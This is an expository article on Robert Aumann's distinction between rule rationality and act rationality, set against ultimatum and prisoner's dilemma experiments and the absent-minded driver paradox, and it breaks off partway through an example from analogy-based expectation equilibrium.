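# Rule rationality and act rationality in economic behaviour and games

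## What is puzzling about cooperation and fairness in one-shot games?

Economists and game theorists judge behaviour by two standards, act rationality and rule rationality. A person is act rational if they choose the best act in each situation. A person is rule rational if they follow a rule that does best on average over the situations where they apply it, even though it does badly in some of them. Since the early 1980s, economists have argued over laboratory findings that people turn down money when they think an offer is unfair, and cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, although a different act would have paid them more. The game theorist Robert Aumann attributes this behaviour to rules that work well for people in other situations.

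An act here is a single choice in a single situation, such as refusing one particular offer. A rule maps what a person perceives of their situation to an act. "Refuse any offer below a quarter of the total" is a rule that someone could apply at a market stall as easily as in a laboratory. The environment is the set of situations the person may face, with the probability of each. Judging a rule ex ante means averaging its results over the environment before anyone knows which situation will arise.

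Averaging of this kind comes from the theory of expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the person likes better. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Economists call a person rational if they make the choice with the highest expected utility.

That definition doesn't require people to be selfish. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) recall in *How Werner Güth’s ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, assumed for simplicity that everybody wants money, although their axioms allow people to care about anything, including other people's income. But experimenters can control money and not utility, so they state a game's payoffs in money, and the textbook prediction is for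 players who want as much of it for themselves as they can get.

### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people, Ann and Bob, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, one version of which used the following payoffs, in points exchanged for money. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

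| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 500, 500 | 90, 600 |
| **Ann defects** | 600, 90 | 200, 200 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 600 points by defecting and 500 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 200 by defecting and 90 by cooperating. She gets more points by defecting whatever Bob does, so game theorists call defection a dominant strategy, and the same is true for Bob. If each player wants the most points for themselves, both therefore defect and get 200 each, when they could have had 500 each if both had cooperated.

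The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Suppose four people have $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the four. Each person gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they give, so giving loses money no matter what the others do. Yet if all four give everything, each leaves with $20, and if nobody gives, each leaves with $10. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of $30 becomes $60, everyone receives $15, and the person who gave nothing leaves with $25, the most anyone can get.

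Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game to the laboratory in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if they reject it, both players get nothing. Suppose the sum is $40 and the proposer offers the responder $5. A responder who cares only about money accepts, because $5 is more than nothing.

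### Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection and the folk theorem

The players in a one-shot game play it once and never meet again. In a repeated game, the same people play many times, so each can reward or punish how the others played earlier.

The basic tool for predicting play in either case is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do at every point the game might reach. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect.

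The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to accept $15 or more and refuse less, and the proposer offers $15. The proposer cannot gain by changing the offer, since the responder would refuse a lower one and a higher one would give money away. The responder cannot gain either, since refusing the $15 means getting nothing, and being willing to accept less changes nothing when the offer is $15. The same argument works for $3, $33 or any other amount, so any division of the money is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

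In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium that also prescribes best replies at every later point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The $15 equilibrium fails this test because it depends on the responder's plan to refuse offers such as $10, and refusing $10 would cost the responder $10. Without such empty threats, the responder accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. If the players must use whole dollars and the proposer may not offer zero, the only subgame-perfect division of $40 is 39 to 1.

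Samuelson (2004) notes in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* that theorists often regard subgame perfection as obviously compelling in games like this one, where two players move once each and no information is hidden. That is partly why the experimental results made such an impression.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation rational even for people who care only about their own points. Suppose Ann and Bob play the game in the table repeatedly, with some chance of another round after each one. Each follows the plan "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". If Ann defects today, she gains 100 points because she gets 600 instead of 500, but she loses 300 points in each later round because she gets 200 instead of 500. When the chance of another round is one in four, her gain equals her expected loss. At any higher chance, she expects to lose more than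 she gains by defecting, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. When players care enough about the future, cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. So can many other arrangements, some very lopsided, as long as each player does better than the worst the others could force on them. The theorem explains how selfish people could sustain cooperation, but it does not help in choosing among the possible equilibria. It does not apply to a game that people play only once, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

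### What people do in the laboratory

According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, inexperienced players in the 1982 experiment played 21 ultimatum games for sums of no more than 10 German marks. The average offer was 37%, and the most common offer, made by seven of the 21 proposers, was half. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average fell to 32% and only two proposers offered an equal split. These offers were closer to the textbook prediction, but responders rejected five of the 21.

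Thousands of experiments have followed. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. In *Ultimatum game*, a later meta-analysis of 42 articles, Tisserand found an average offer of 42.3%.

The overall rejection rate understates how firmly people refuse low offers, because proposers seldom make them. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that responders almost always accept 40% to 50% of the money, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20%. This pattern has large exceptions. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 58% of American students accepted an offer of 10%, compared with 2% of Kenyan farmers. Responders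 among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon accepted almost any offer, and the most common offer was 15%.

Proposers' generosity in the ultimatum game is fairly easy to explain. Güth and Kocher point out that, given how often responders refuse, an offer of about 40% or an equal split earns the proposer most. Proposers also give more than they do in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, take this as a sign that proposers are guarding against rejection as well as being kind. Responders' refusals are harder to explain, because responders move last and have nobody left to influence within the game, yet they give up the money they were offered and leave both players with nothing.

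Small sums alone do not seem to explain why people do this. In 2004, Samuelson reviewed experiments that varied the stakes, the country, the anonymity and the players' experience, and found no combination of conditions that reliably produced the subgame-perfect outcome. List, Hoffman and colleagues later came closest in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, which used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in northeast India. The largest sum was worth roughly 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, responders became less likely to refuse the same percentage, and rejection rates approached zero at the highest stakes. Polachek and colleagues relay a warning that the sample, 916 people across all conditions, was modest for so broad a conclusion. Still, the result suggests that people consider how much money they lose by refusing. It does not explain why so many still refuse when they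 lose a few hours' wages by doing so.

About half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. Gächter and colleagues had 1,609 people recruited online play the game once against a stranger. Across eight sets of payoffs, the share who cooperated ranged from 47% to 64%, and it was 61% with the payoffs in the table above. Students at the University of Nottingham, who played all eight versions without learning any results in between, cooperated less, at 28% to 49%. Cooperation also falls steeply as people gain experience by playing repeatedly against new opponents.

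Two details of these results are hard to explain as random noise. First, cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs, which should make no difference to a player who wants only money, because defection is dominant in all eight versions. Cooperation was 47% in a version where mutual defection paid 400 and a lone cooperator got 180, and across the experiments people cooperated more when mutual cooperation offered a larger gain over mutual defection. Second, people who thought their partner likely to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves, whereas a money-maximiser with the same belief would have defected to try to collect the 600.

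### Three families of explanation

One type of explanation is that people make mistakes because they misunderstand the game or have not yet learned how to play it. Another is that people have social preferences, meaning that their own utility function includes a taste for fairness, reciprocity or other people's welfare. A third, which includes Aumann's proposal, is that people in the laboratory follow rules that suit other situations.

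Mistakes are a more plausible explanation of cooperation than of rejection. Cooperation falls with experience, as one would expect if newcomers were confused. But a responder only has to compare some money with none, and Samuelson asks what there could be to learn in so simple a game. Güth and Kocher add that if people made errors less often when more money was at stake, they would seldom refuse substantial sums, yet they often do.

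Social preferences explain more of the evidence, provided that they include a dislike of being worse off than others as well as kindness. A wish to make the group richer could lead someone to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but not to reject an offer in the ultimatum game, since rejection, as Güth and Kocher observe, amounts to burning money. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model explains rejection by subtracting a penalty from a person's utility for every dollar by which somebody else is ahead. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, which draws on 26 articles, reports an average penalty of 0.426 per dollar. A responder with this coefficient who is offered $8 out of $40 would end up $24 behind the proposer by accepting. The penalty would be about $10.20, more than the $8 gained, so the responder refuses. The break-even offer is about $9.20, or 23% of the total, which is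 close to where rejections become common.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the people who built such models used ultimatum results as a guide. A model based only on final amounts also cannot easily explain why, as van Damme reports, responders are more likely to accept a nine-to-one split when chance produced it or when the rules left the proposer no fairer option. Responders seem to care how the split came about as well as how large their share is.

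The preference account and the rule account can predict the same refusal but imply different judgments about whether it was a good choice. If the responder has a taste for punishing unfairness, turning down $5 is act rational because the satisfaction is worth more to them than the money. If the responder is following a rule that works well in ordinary bargaining, where people meet again and learn how others have behaved, the refusal is a poor act in this game and can be defended only by how well the rule works across the other situations where people use it.

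## What did Aumann propose?

Aumann proposes that people play one-shot games by following rules that evolution and experience have adapted to more common situations. A mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and winner of the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, he came to this argument from the theory of repeated games.

### From lecture topic to synthesis

Aumann first presented the idea in 1986, in a memorial lecture at Northwestern University. The lecture surveyed bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited powers of calculation. Kellogg School of Management's *Robert J. Aumann* lists later versions at Stanford in 1989, Monterey in 1992 and Stony Brook in 1994, and he published the lecture as a journal article in 1997. Rule rationality is one of about a dozen topics in the discussion-paper version, *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995).

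Aumann devoted a 2008 paper, *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality*, to the idea. He now proposed that people adopt the rule with the highest average utility over many situations that look alike to them, instead of maximising utility in each one. He compared this with rule utilitarianism, which judges moral rules rather than single acts by their consequences. He also suggested that the idea might reconcile mainstream, or neoclassical, economics, which assumes that people do the best they can for themselves, with behavioural economics, which studies the rules of thumb that people actually use and the mistakes that follow. The argument was informal, as Rtischev (2012) points out in *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality*.

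By 2019 Aumann had made the reconciliation his main claim. In *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019), he argued that people follow rules that usually work well but can fail in "exceptional or contrived scenarios". He reasoned that evolution produces rules of behaviour as well as physical features, and that it responds to common situations. He was blunter in the abstract of a lecture that January, published in Georgia Tech's *Nobel Laureate Robert Aumann Lecture* (2019), where he concluded that "on the whole, people act rationally" and called the common complaint that people don't behave as economists think "simply unfounded".

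In August 2025 Aumann spoke at Lindau in Germany, where Nobel laureates lecture to young economists. In the abstract of his talk, *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* (2025), he called the mainstream and behavioural positions "perfectly consistent". He mentioned only contrived scenarios as places where rules fail, leaving out the word "exceptional", which he had used before. He may have been saving space, but the two words mean different things. Buying a house is exceptional for most people, who do it only a few times in their lives, but it is not contrived.

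Aumann also brought culture into the argument gradually. He had long said that people learn some of their rules, but in the 2019 abstract he wrote only of "evolutionary processes". A later abstract, published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, repeats the passage almost word for word and adds "both biological and cultural". In *Economics Embracing our Warts and All Selves*, Skuse (2022) reported that Aumann also said in his 2022 lecture that rules of thumb evolved biologically or culturally. In the 2025 abstract, Aumann wrote only that behavioural rules "have evolved".

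The addition makes the theory more plausible in one way, because customs can differ between neighbouring societies and change within a generation. Genes change slowly, so rules that came only from biological evolution would suit the distant past and could hardly explain why the Machiguenga accept offers that Kenyan farmers refuse.

But it also weakens the reason for expecting rules to be good ones. Skuse reports that Aumann told his audience that "the rules that don't benefit the users will not survive". This is roughly true of a gene that harms the animal carrying it. People, however, pick up habits from parents, neighbours and advertisers, and a habit can spread because it benefits whoever is teaching it. The survival of a cultural rule is therefore not enough to show that its users gain from it, and that has to be shown separately.

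### Act, rule and mechanism

Aumann gives his fullest definitions in *Rule Rationality* (2017), the slides for a lecture in Louvain. An act-rational person maximises over acts and will, "in each decision situation, choose an act that's best in that situation". A rule-rational person maximises over rules and will, for each kind of situation, "choose a rule that's best on the whole, or usually ...". He describes act rationality as deliberate and conscious, and rule rationality as evolutionary, learned and subconscious.

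A rule covers a kind of situation, so someone has to decide which situations are of the same kind. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, write of rules of thumb that "bundle different games together". Aumann's 2008 version groups situations that appear similar to the person deciding. A theorist treats an anonymous ultimatum game and haggling as different games, but a responder may see both as someone trying to keep too much of the money.

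The phrase "on the whole, or usually" is less careful because it covers two standards that can conflict. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, a rule gains someone $1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses them $500 on the remaining day. It is usually the better rule, but it leaves them $401 worse off over the hundred days. Aumann's 2008 paper used the average, which makes this a bad rule. At the end of the 2017 slides, though, Aumann calls rules of thumb "often optimal", meaning that no other rule would do better in most situations, and this rule meets that standard. The average is the better measure of whether a rule serves its user because it includes the size of each loss.

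To analyse an example, Aumann names the act that would be best in the situation, then the rule that people or animals follow, and then the mechanism that carries out the rule. The mechanism, usually a feeling or an instinct, lets the rule work without anybody knowing what the rule is for.

Aumann begins with an experiment with bees on artificial flowers, which Andreas Bertsch ran around 1985 and Aumann lists as unpublished. The best act for the bee is to look for food anywhere. Instead, it follows the rule "go by experience", using a "learning window", a limited period in which it learns what it will act on later. In a meadow, experience is a good guide because flowers like the ones that held nectar before are likely to hold it again. An experimenter who decides which flowers to fill can break that connection, and the bee then misses food it could have had.

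Aumann uses evolution and the survival of the fittest to explain why we might expect a bee to behave rationally. Bees presumably don't calculate the expected nectar from each flower. If their behaviour is still close to what that calculation would recommend, then something other than calculation can produce rational behaviour, and the same might be true of people. Since Bertsch's results are not in print, the example is better as an illustration of the theory than as evidence for it.

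In Aumann's ultimatum game, two players divide $100. In his summary, most proposers offer the responder $35 or more and the responder accepts, while responders usually refuse $20. The best act is to take the $20, but the rule is "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!" He lists pride, self-respect, insult and revenge as mechanisms. A responder who turns down $20 does so because they feel insulted, not because they are thinking about evolution or average payoffs.

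He then lists "reputational effects" as an irrelevant explanation, which is surprising from a theorist of repeated games, but he means that they are irrelevant to this particular refusal. The players sit in separate rooms, do not know each other and interact only once, so a responder who refuses $20 cannot gain a reputation for toughness that will help them later. Outside the laboratory they often can, because a trader who gets away with a bad offer may try it again, and other traders may hear about it. Aumann has explained revenge in repeated games in this way, using the same image of someone who takes revenge now so that the other person won't kick them in the stomach next time. Reputation can therefore explain why refusing insulting offers is a good rule, and why people have the pride that makes them follow it, even in a laboratory where they have no reputation to gain.

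This brings Aumann close to the economists who explain refusals by social preferences, since a responder who feels insulted wants to refuse. But they can call the refusal act rational, whereas Aumann calls it irrational because he equates rationality with self-interest and the responder leaves with less money. He also offers a reason for the taste to exist. Fehr and Schmidt's model quantifies people's dislike of having less than others but does not explain why they have it.

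### Hunger, Linda and the roulette wheel

Aumann gives many other examples, which vary a lot in quality. Hunger is probably the best. People usually eat because they are hungry and enjoy food, rather than because they have worked out how much energy they need, and these feelings keep them alive. The rule's function is beyond dispute, its mechanism is familiar to everyone, and it is easy to see how it could go wrong for a person surrounded by cheap sweets.

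The Linda problem is harder. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who founded modern behavioural economics, described Linda, a bright, outspoken young woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

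Aumann classifies the Linda result under "relevance" and compares it with an old riddle. A traveller going to St Ives meets a man with seven wives, each with seven sacks, each with seven cats, each with seven kits. The question is how many were going to St Ives. Adding everybody up gives 2,802, but the answer is one, because only the traveller was going. Both puzzles include details that have no bearing on the answer. In ordinary conversation people mention details because they matter, so using what one is told is a good rule most of the time. This is a reasonable explanation of the Linda result.

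Anchoring is the weakest of the examples Aumann spells out. In the experiment, people watched a roulette wheel spin and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African states. Their estimates were correlated with the number on the wheel. Aumann again appeals to relevance. If someone mentions a number just before asking for an estimate, the number often does contain a hint. But these people had seen it come from a roulette wheel. "Use the number unless you have just watched a wheel produce it" seems an easy rule to follow, and it would do at least as well everywhere. To call the actual habit optimal, Aumann would need to explain why people could not have acquired the better one, perhaps because checking where every number came from takes too much effort.

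Aumann gives little more than a name for several other entries. In an earlier set of slides, *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, he lists the endowment effect (people demand more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it), the overweighting of recent events, and probability matching (people choose options in proportion to how often each one succeeds). For each of these, someone still has to identify the rule, where it works, and how much it gains there.

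### Kahneman and Smith

Aumann likes to introduce the subject with the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, which Kahneman shared with Vernon Smith. As he puts it, Kahneman showed that people are irrational and Smith showed that they are rational. Kahneman had used surveys and experiments to show that people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable errors. Smith had set up markets in the laboratory and found, to his surprise, that prices came very close to the theoretical level where supply equals demand.

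Aumann finds his answer in a 1974 sentence by Kahneman and Tversky, who wrote that rules of thumb are in general "quite useful, but sometimes they lead to severe and systematic errors". According to Aumann, Smith studied the "in general" and Kahneman studied the "sometimes", so both were right. He presents rule rationality as the synthesis in Hegel's scheme of thesis, antithesis and synthesis.

The reconciliation works within limits. A person can have excellent eyesight and still be fooled by optical illusions, which psychologists study to learn how vision works. Anybody who concluded from those illusions that people cannot see would wrongly treat them as representative.

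Still, Smith's and Kahneman's findings differ in more than how usual the situations were. Smith's markets were also laboratory inventions, so artificiality alone cannot explain why people do badly in Kahneman's experiments. Smith measured prices, whereas Kahneman measured the judgments of individuals. A market price can be right even when many traders make mistakes, if the mistakes cancel out or better-informed traders take advantage of them. Smith's results are therefore weaker evidence that individuals follow good rules than Aumann's summary suggests.

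### Which school does the synthesis favour?

Skuse quotes Aumann as saying in 2022 that "behavioural economics is what makes mainstream economics work". On this view, mainstream economists predict more or less correctly what people will do, and behavioural economists describe the mechanisms that produce the predicted behaviour.

One could equally say that Aumann has conceded the behavioural economists' case. The philosopher and economist Erik Angner argues along these lines in *We're all behavioral economists now* (2019). His target is Raj Chetty, who had proposed adding psychological factors to standard models whenever they improve predictions. Angner does not discuss Aumann, but much of his argument carries over. He writes that neoclassical economists after the Second World War set out to do without unobservable things in people's heads. Behavioural economists have always been willing to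 use standard models where they work, and they also use them as a benchmark for measuring errors. A theory that combines standard models with psychological factors is therefore behavioural. By this test Aumann's theory is behavioural, because it treats pride and insult as causes of behaviour.

Angner also asks how two groups of economists could have disagreed so fiercely for decades if their views did not conflict. Aumann could answer that each side might have generalised from the situations it happened to study.

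Aumann would have to answer the main charge by saying that he keeps maximisation but applies it to rules instead of individual acts. Chetty adds a psychological factor when he needs one to explain the data. Aumann wants to explain why people have that factor rather than another, and his explanation is that the rule it carries out does better than the alternatives. Showing this case by case would be a substantial gain for mainstream theory. But to predict whether a particular responder in the ultimatum game will take $20, an economist needs to know the rule and what triggers it, and assuming that people maximise their own payoff gives the wrong answer. Angner is right about the method economists would have to use day to day, though Aumann may still be right about where the rules came from. The statement that people do not act as economists think is truer of the ultimatum game than Aumann allows.

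### What counts as contrived?

Aumann needs a way to tell contrived situations from normal ones, but he does not define either. At Lindau in 2022, according to Skuse, he took well-known examples of irrationality and either showed that the behaviour was beneficial in most situations or set the example aside as too contrived to matter for economics. If both responses are always available, no finding could count against the theory, because evolution would explain any rule that does well and any rule that does badly could be dismissed as a response to a contrived situation.

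In the earlier slides, Aumann rejects the view that irrationality caused the 2008 financial crisis and argues that borrowers, loan officers and bank executives were responding to bad incentives. That may well be correct, but it explains their behaviour by act rationality, and he does not say in advance when people will calculate and when they will follow a rule.

A defender can repair much of this by first describing the environment and how common each situation is in it, then working out which rule does best there, and only then predicting where people will go wrong. In the ultimatum game, they would predict that people refuse more readily when a situation resembles ordinary bargaining, whether or not refusing can benefit them, and experimenters can test that. The rule can't simply be to refuse insulting offers, because in the villages in northeast India people almost stopped refusing low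 offers when the sums were enormous. "Refuse insulting offers unless refusing costs too much" is a sensible rule, but a defender has to include any such exception before seeing the results for it to count as a prediction.

### Situations that are common, costly or both

Even a good definition of "contrived" would not cover some of the failures that matter most. Angner notes that people seldom make major decisions about saving, work or where to live, and that the consequences come late, so they have few chances to learn from experience. One would expect learned rules to be poor in these conditions.

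Two other laureates gave examples at the same Lindau meeting in 2022. Richard Thaler described a plan that lets employees agree to raise their retirement contributions over time, up to a cap, unless they opt out. In the first company to try it, saving rates tripled in three years. Daniel McFadden had studied how older Americans choose among about 50 insurance plans for prescription drugs. Each year roughly 90% keep the plan they have, even when their medical needs or the plan's costs have changed substantially. Skuse reports that McFadden estimated that inattention raises their drug costs by about 20%, and that those on low incomes overspend by about 10% of their income.

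Aumann could reply that "stick with what you have" is a rule for the whole of life. It saves people from reconsidering hundreds of small choices, and the loss on drug insurance is only one of its results. This reply is fair and follows from his definition, so a costly mistake does not by itself refute rule rationality. But concluding that people on the whole act rationally requires adding up the gains and losses, including the rare large losses, and Aumann argues from evolution instead. His explanation of why people refuse $20 does not depend on that calculation, because it needs only a rule that works well in ordinary bargaining.

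Another difficulty is that other people profit from rules that misfire. McFadden's examples include subscriptions that start at a low price and renew automatically, from companies that hide the regular rate and make it hard to cancel. These companies depend on customers who rarely check, so they have good reason to create more situations in which not checking is expensive. Similar exploitation has long happened in nature, without any experimenter arranging it. In one of Aumann's examples, some orchids look and smell like a female bee, and the males that try to mate with them carry off their pollen.

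## When can the best rule differ from the best act?

If a rule fails in some cases, one can describe a better rule that makes an exception for them. A male bee would waste less time if it courted other bees but not orchids, and a responder would earn more by refusing insulting offers at the market but accepting them in anonymous experiments. Aumann therefore has to explain why people and animals don't follow these better rules.

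### The value of a rule

Write p(s) for the probability of situation s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in that situation. A rule r chooses the act r(s) in situation s. Its value V(r) is its average payoff over the environment, where Σ means adding up over all situations:

V(r) = Σ p(s) × u(r(s), s)

Suppose that an agent recognises every situation, can adopt any rule, can think without using time or effort, and faces nobody whose behaviour depends on the rule. A rule that chooses the best act in every situation then has an average payoff at least as high as any other rule's. If a rule chooses a worse act in some situation, correcting only that choice raises the average by the probability of the situation times the payoff gained. Under these conditions, the best rule therefore chooses a best act in every situation that has any chance of arising.

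The gain from making an exception to a rule can be tiny. Suppose one insulting offer in a thousand comes in an anonymous one-shot game, where refusing it costs the responder $20. Accepting insulting offers in those games raises the responder's average payoff by two cents per insulting offer. Even that small gain means "refuse insulting offers everywhere" cannot be the best rule for an agent who meets the conditions.

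*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) cites a similar result for plans that unfold over time. If people remember everything they have known and done, the plan that is best at the start is still best at every later point they reach.

Anyone who claims that a rule does better than case-by-case choice must therefore say which condition fails. There are five main possibilities:

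- Thinking is costly, so finding the best act can cost more than it gains.
- Some situations look the same to the agent, who has to treat them in the same way.
- Payoffs combine across situations, so the value of an act in one depends on what happens in others.
- Other people respond to the rule, as when a trader makes better offers to someone with a reputation for refusing bad ones.
- Other people follow the same rule, so a change to it changes what all of them do.

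### Costly thinking

In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) describes the "rational man" of economic theory as someone who can calculate without limit and never makes a mistake. Rubinstein warns that the short formula for choosing the best option can hide a very complex calculation.

Suppose instead that a person needs effort to find out which of two situations they are in. Situation A arises 95% of the time and situation B 5% of the time. Telling them apart lowers the payoff by 0.5 per decision. The payoffs are as follows.

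| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| **Act x** | 10 | 0 |
| **Act y** | 8 | 6 |

"Always x" earns 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. Checking first, then choosing x in A and y in B, earns 9.8 before the cost of checking and 9.3 after it. "Always x" therefore does better on average, even though it earns nothing in B, where y would have earned 6.

If B arises 10% of the time, "always x" earns 9.0 and checking earns 9.1. Checking gains 6 whenever B arises, so it beats "always x" once the probability of B exceeds one in twelve. When B makes up more than three-quarters of cases, "always y" does better than checking. The stakes also matter. If choosing x in B meant losing 20, checking would be worthwhile even if B arose only 5% of the time.

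Samuelson (2001), in *Analogies, adaptation, and anomalies*, built a theory of games on this trade-off. People have a stock of models, or analogies, and apply whichever seems to suit the interaction. Finer models lead to better decisions but take up scarce reasoning. Samuelson concludes that people will look rational in interactions that are important and distinctive, and may behave oddly in those that are rare, minor or similar to others. An anonymous ultimatum game for $10 is rare, minor and similar to other interactions, but a game for 1,600 hours' wages is not minor, so his theory fits the results from northeast India. Those results don't settle the matter, since people with a taste for punishing unfairness might also decide that punishment had become too expensive.

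Mistakes, like costs, can make a simple rule better than choosing case by case. The economist Ronald Heiner argued in 1983 that people who cannot reliably identify the best option may do better by restricting themselves to simple ones, as Halevy and Feltkamp (2005) recount in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*. Suppose checking in the example above is free, but the person misreads the situation one time in five. They now earn 9.36, which is still less than the 9.5 from "always x". Situation A is so common that they lose more from mistakes there than they gain in B.

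A defender of act rationality can accept all of this. Someone who hasn't checked expects 9.5 from x and 7.9 from y, so x is the best act given what they know, and deciding whether to check is itself an act. But that decision also takes effort, because to judge whether checking is worth 0.5, a person has to make a good estimate of how common B is. At some point they have to stop deliberating and rely on a habit they have not examined.

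This explanation doesn't easily fit responders in the ultimatum game. The experimenter has already told them that the game is anonymous and happens once, so they have nothing to find out. If the mental effort required to accept $20 makes them refuse it, that effort is more likely to lie in overriding their anger than in understanding the facts.

### Situations that look the same

If a person could not tell A from B however much they checked, a rule would have to choose the same act in both. When the probability of B is 5%, the best rule is "always x", and x is also the best act given what the person knows. Only an onlooker with better information would call it a mistake. Piccione and Rubinstein found a stranger case, in which the best rule and the best act seem to differ even from the person's own point of view.

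A driver is planning a late journey home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver is too absent-minded to remember whether they have already passed one.

"Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1. The driver can do better by leaving the decision to chance. If they continue with probability p at each exit, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so their average payoff is

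4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even so, under the best rule the driver gets home on only two trips in nine, reaches the motel on four in nine, and ends up in the disastrous area on the remaining third.

Suppose the driver reconsiders the plan on reaching an exit. Under the plan, they reach the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three-fifths of the exits they reach are first exits. They therefore believe with probability 3/5 that they are at the first exit. If they could now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, their expected payoff would be 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p², which is 1.6 at the planned p of 2/3 and 1.8 at p = 1/3. They want to change the plan even though they have learned nothing new, since they knew all along that they would come to an exit.

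Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. They calculated that the driver would keep to a plan only if it was to continue with probability 4/9. But that plan averages about 1.19 a trip, compared with 1.33 for the plan that was best at the outset.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accepted that a driver reasons differently when planning and when acting, but denied that this was inconsistent. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, regardless of the choice at this one. Exiting now pays 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first, or 1.6 on average. Continuing pays 1 if this is the second exit and an average of 2 if it is the first, which also averages 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*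 (1997), the same three economists call it a general phenomenon that the best decision when planning is also best when acting.

The two sides disagree about whether a driver who changes their mind at one exit should expect to do the same at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when they would face the same circumstances at the next exit. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposed avoiding the problem by describing decisions so that nobody faces two choices they can't tell apart on the same path. The driver then becomes two agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that one agent could always exit while the other always continued. This would give an average payoff of 2, which a single driver who can't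 tell the exits apart could never achieve.

Both sides favour the same plan, so their disagreement has limited importance for rule rationality. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to this plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They also show a limit of Aumann's method, which checks acts one at a time. The best plan always passes the check, but in some decisions that involve forgetting, a worse plan passes too, because improving it would mean changing two acts together. Aumann and his co-authors accept that an absent-minded driver can coordinate acts only before setting out. Choosing a whole rule at once therefore has an advantage, even if the best rule never requires an act that looks bad at the time. An organisation gains the same advantage by writing one set of instructions for many agents who cannot talk to each other.

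### Learning from similar situations

People may also treat situations alike because they have too little experience of each. Suppose a newcomer to a market wants to estimate how often sellers of a rare kind of carpet refuse a low bid. They refuse half the time, but the newcomer has seen only four such bids, and an estimate from four cases is typically wrong by 25 percentage points. Sellers of ordinary carpets refuse 60% of the time, and the newcomer has seen a hundred low bids on those. Using the refusal rate for ordinary carpets as the estimate for the rare kind is typically wrong by only 11 points. The record for the rare carpets becomes the better guide after about 20 cases.

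Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) use it in *Categorization in Games* to explain how people sort situations into categories. In their model, a player gives a situation its own category after seeing it often enough, and otherwise groups it with situations that seem similar. Most people have rarely or never played an anonymous ultimatum game, so they would probably group it with ordinary bargaining.

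Jehiel had already studied how people would play if they learned in this way. In *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (2005), he assumed that players learn only how others behave on average across a class of situations, and choose the best reply to that average. His later survey, *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026), contains a simple algebraic example with two equally common games. Here are your payoffs in the first game, with numbers added. The other player's payoffs are symmetrical.

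| | They play a | They play b |
|---|---|---|
| **You play a** | 3 | 2 |
| **You play b** | 4 | 0 |

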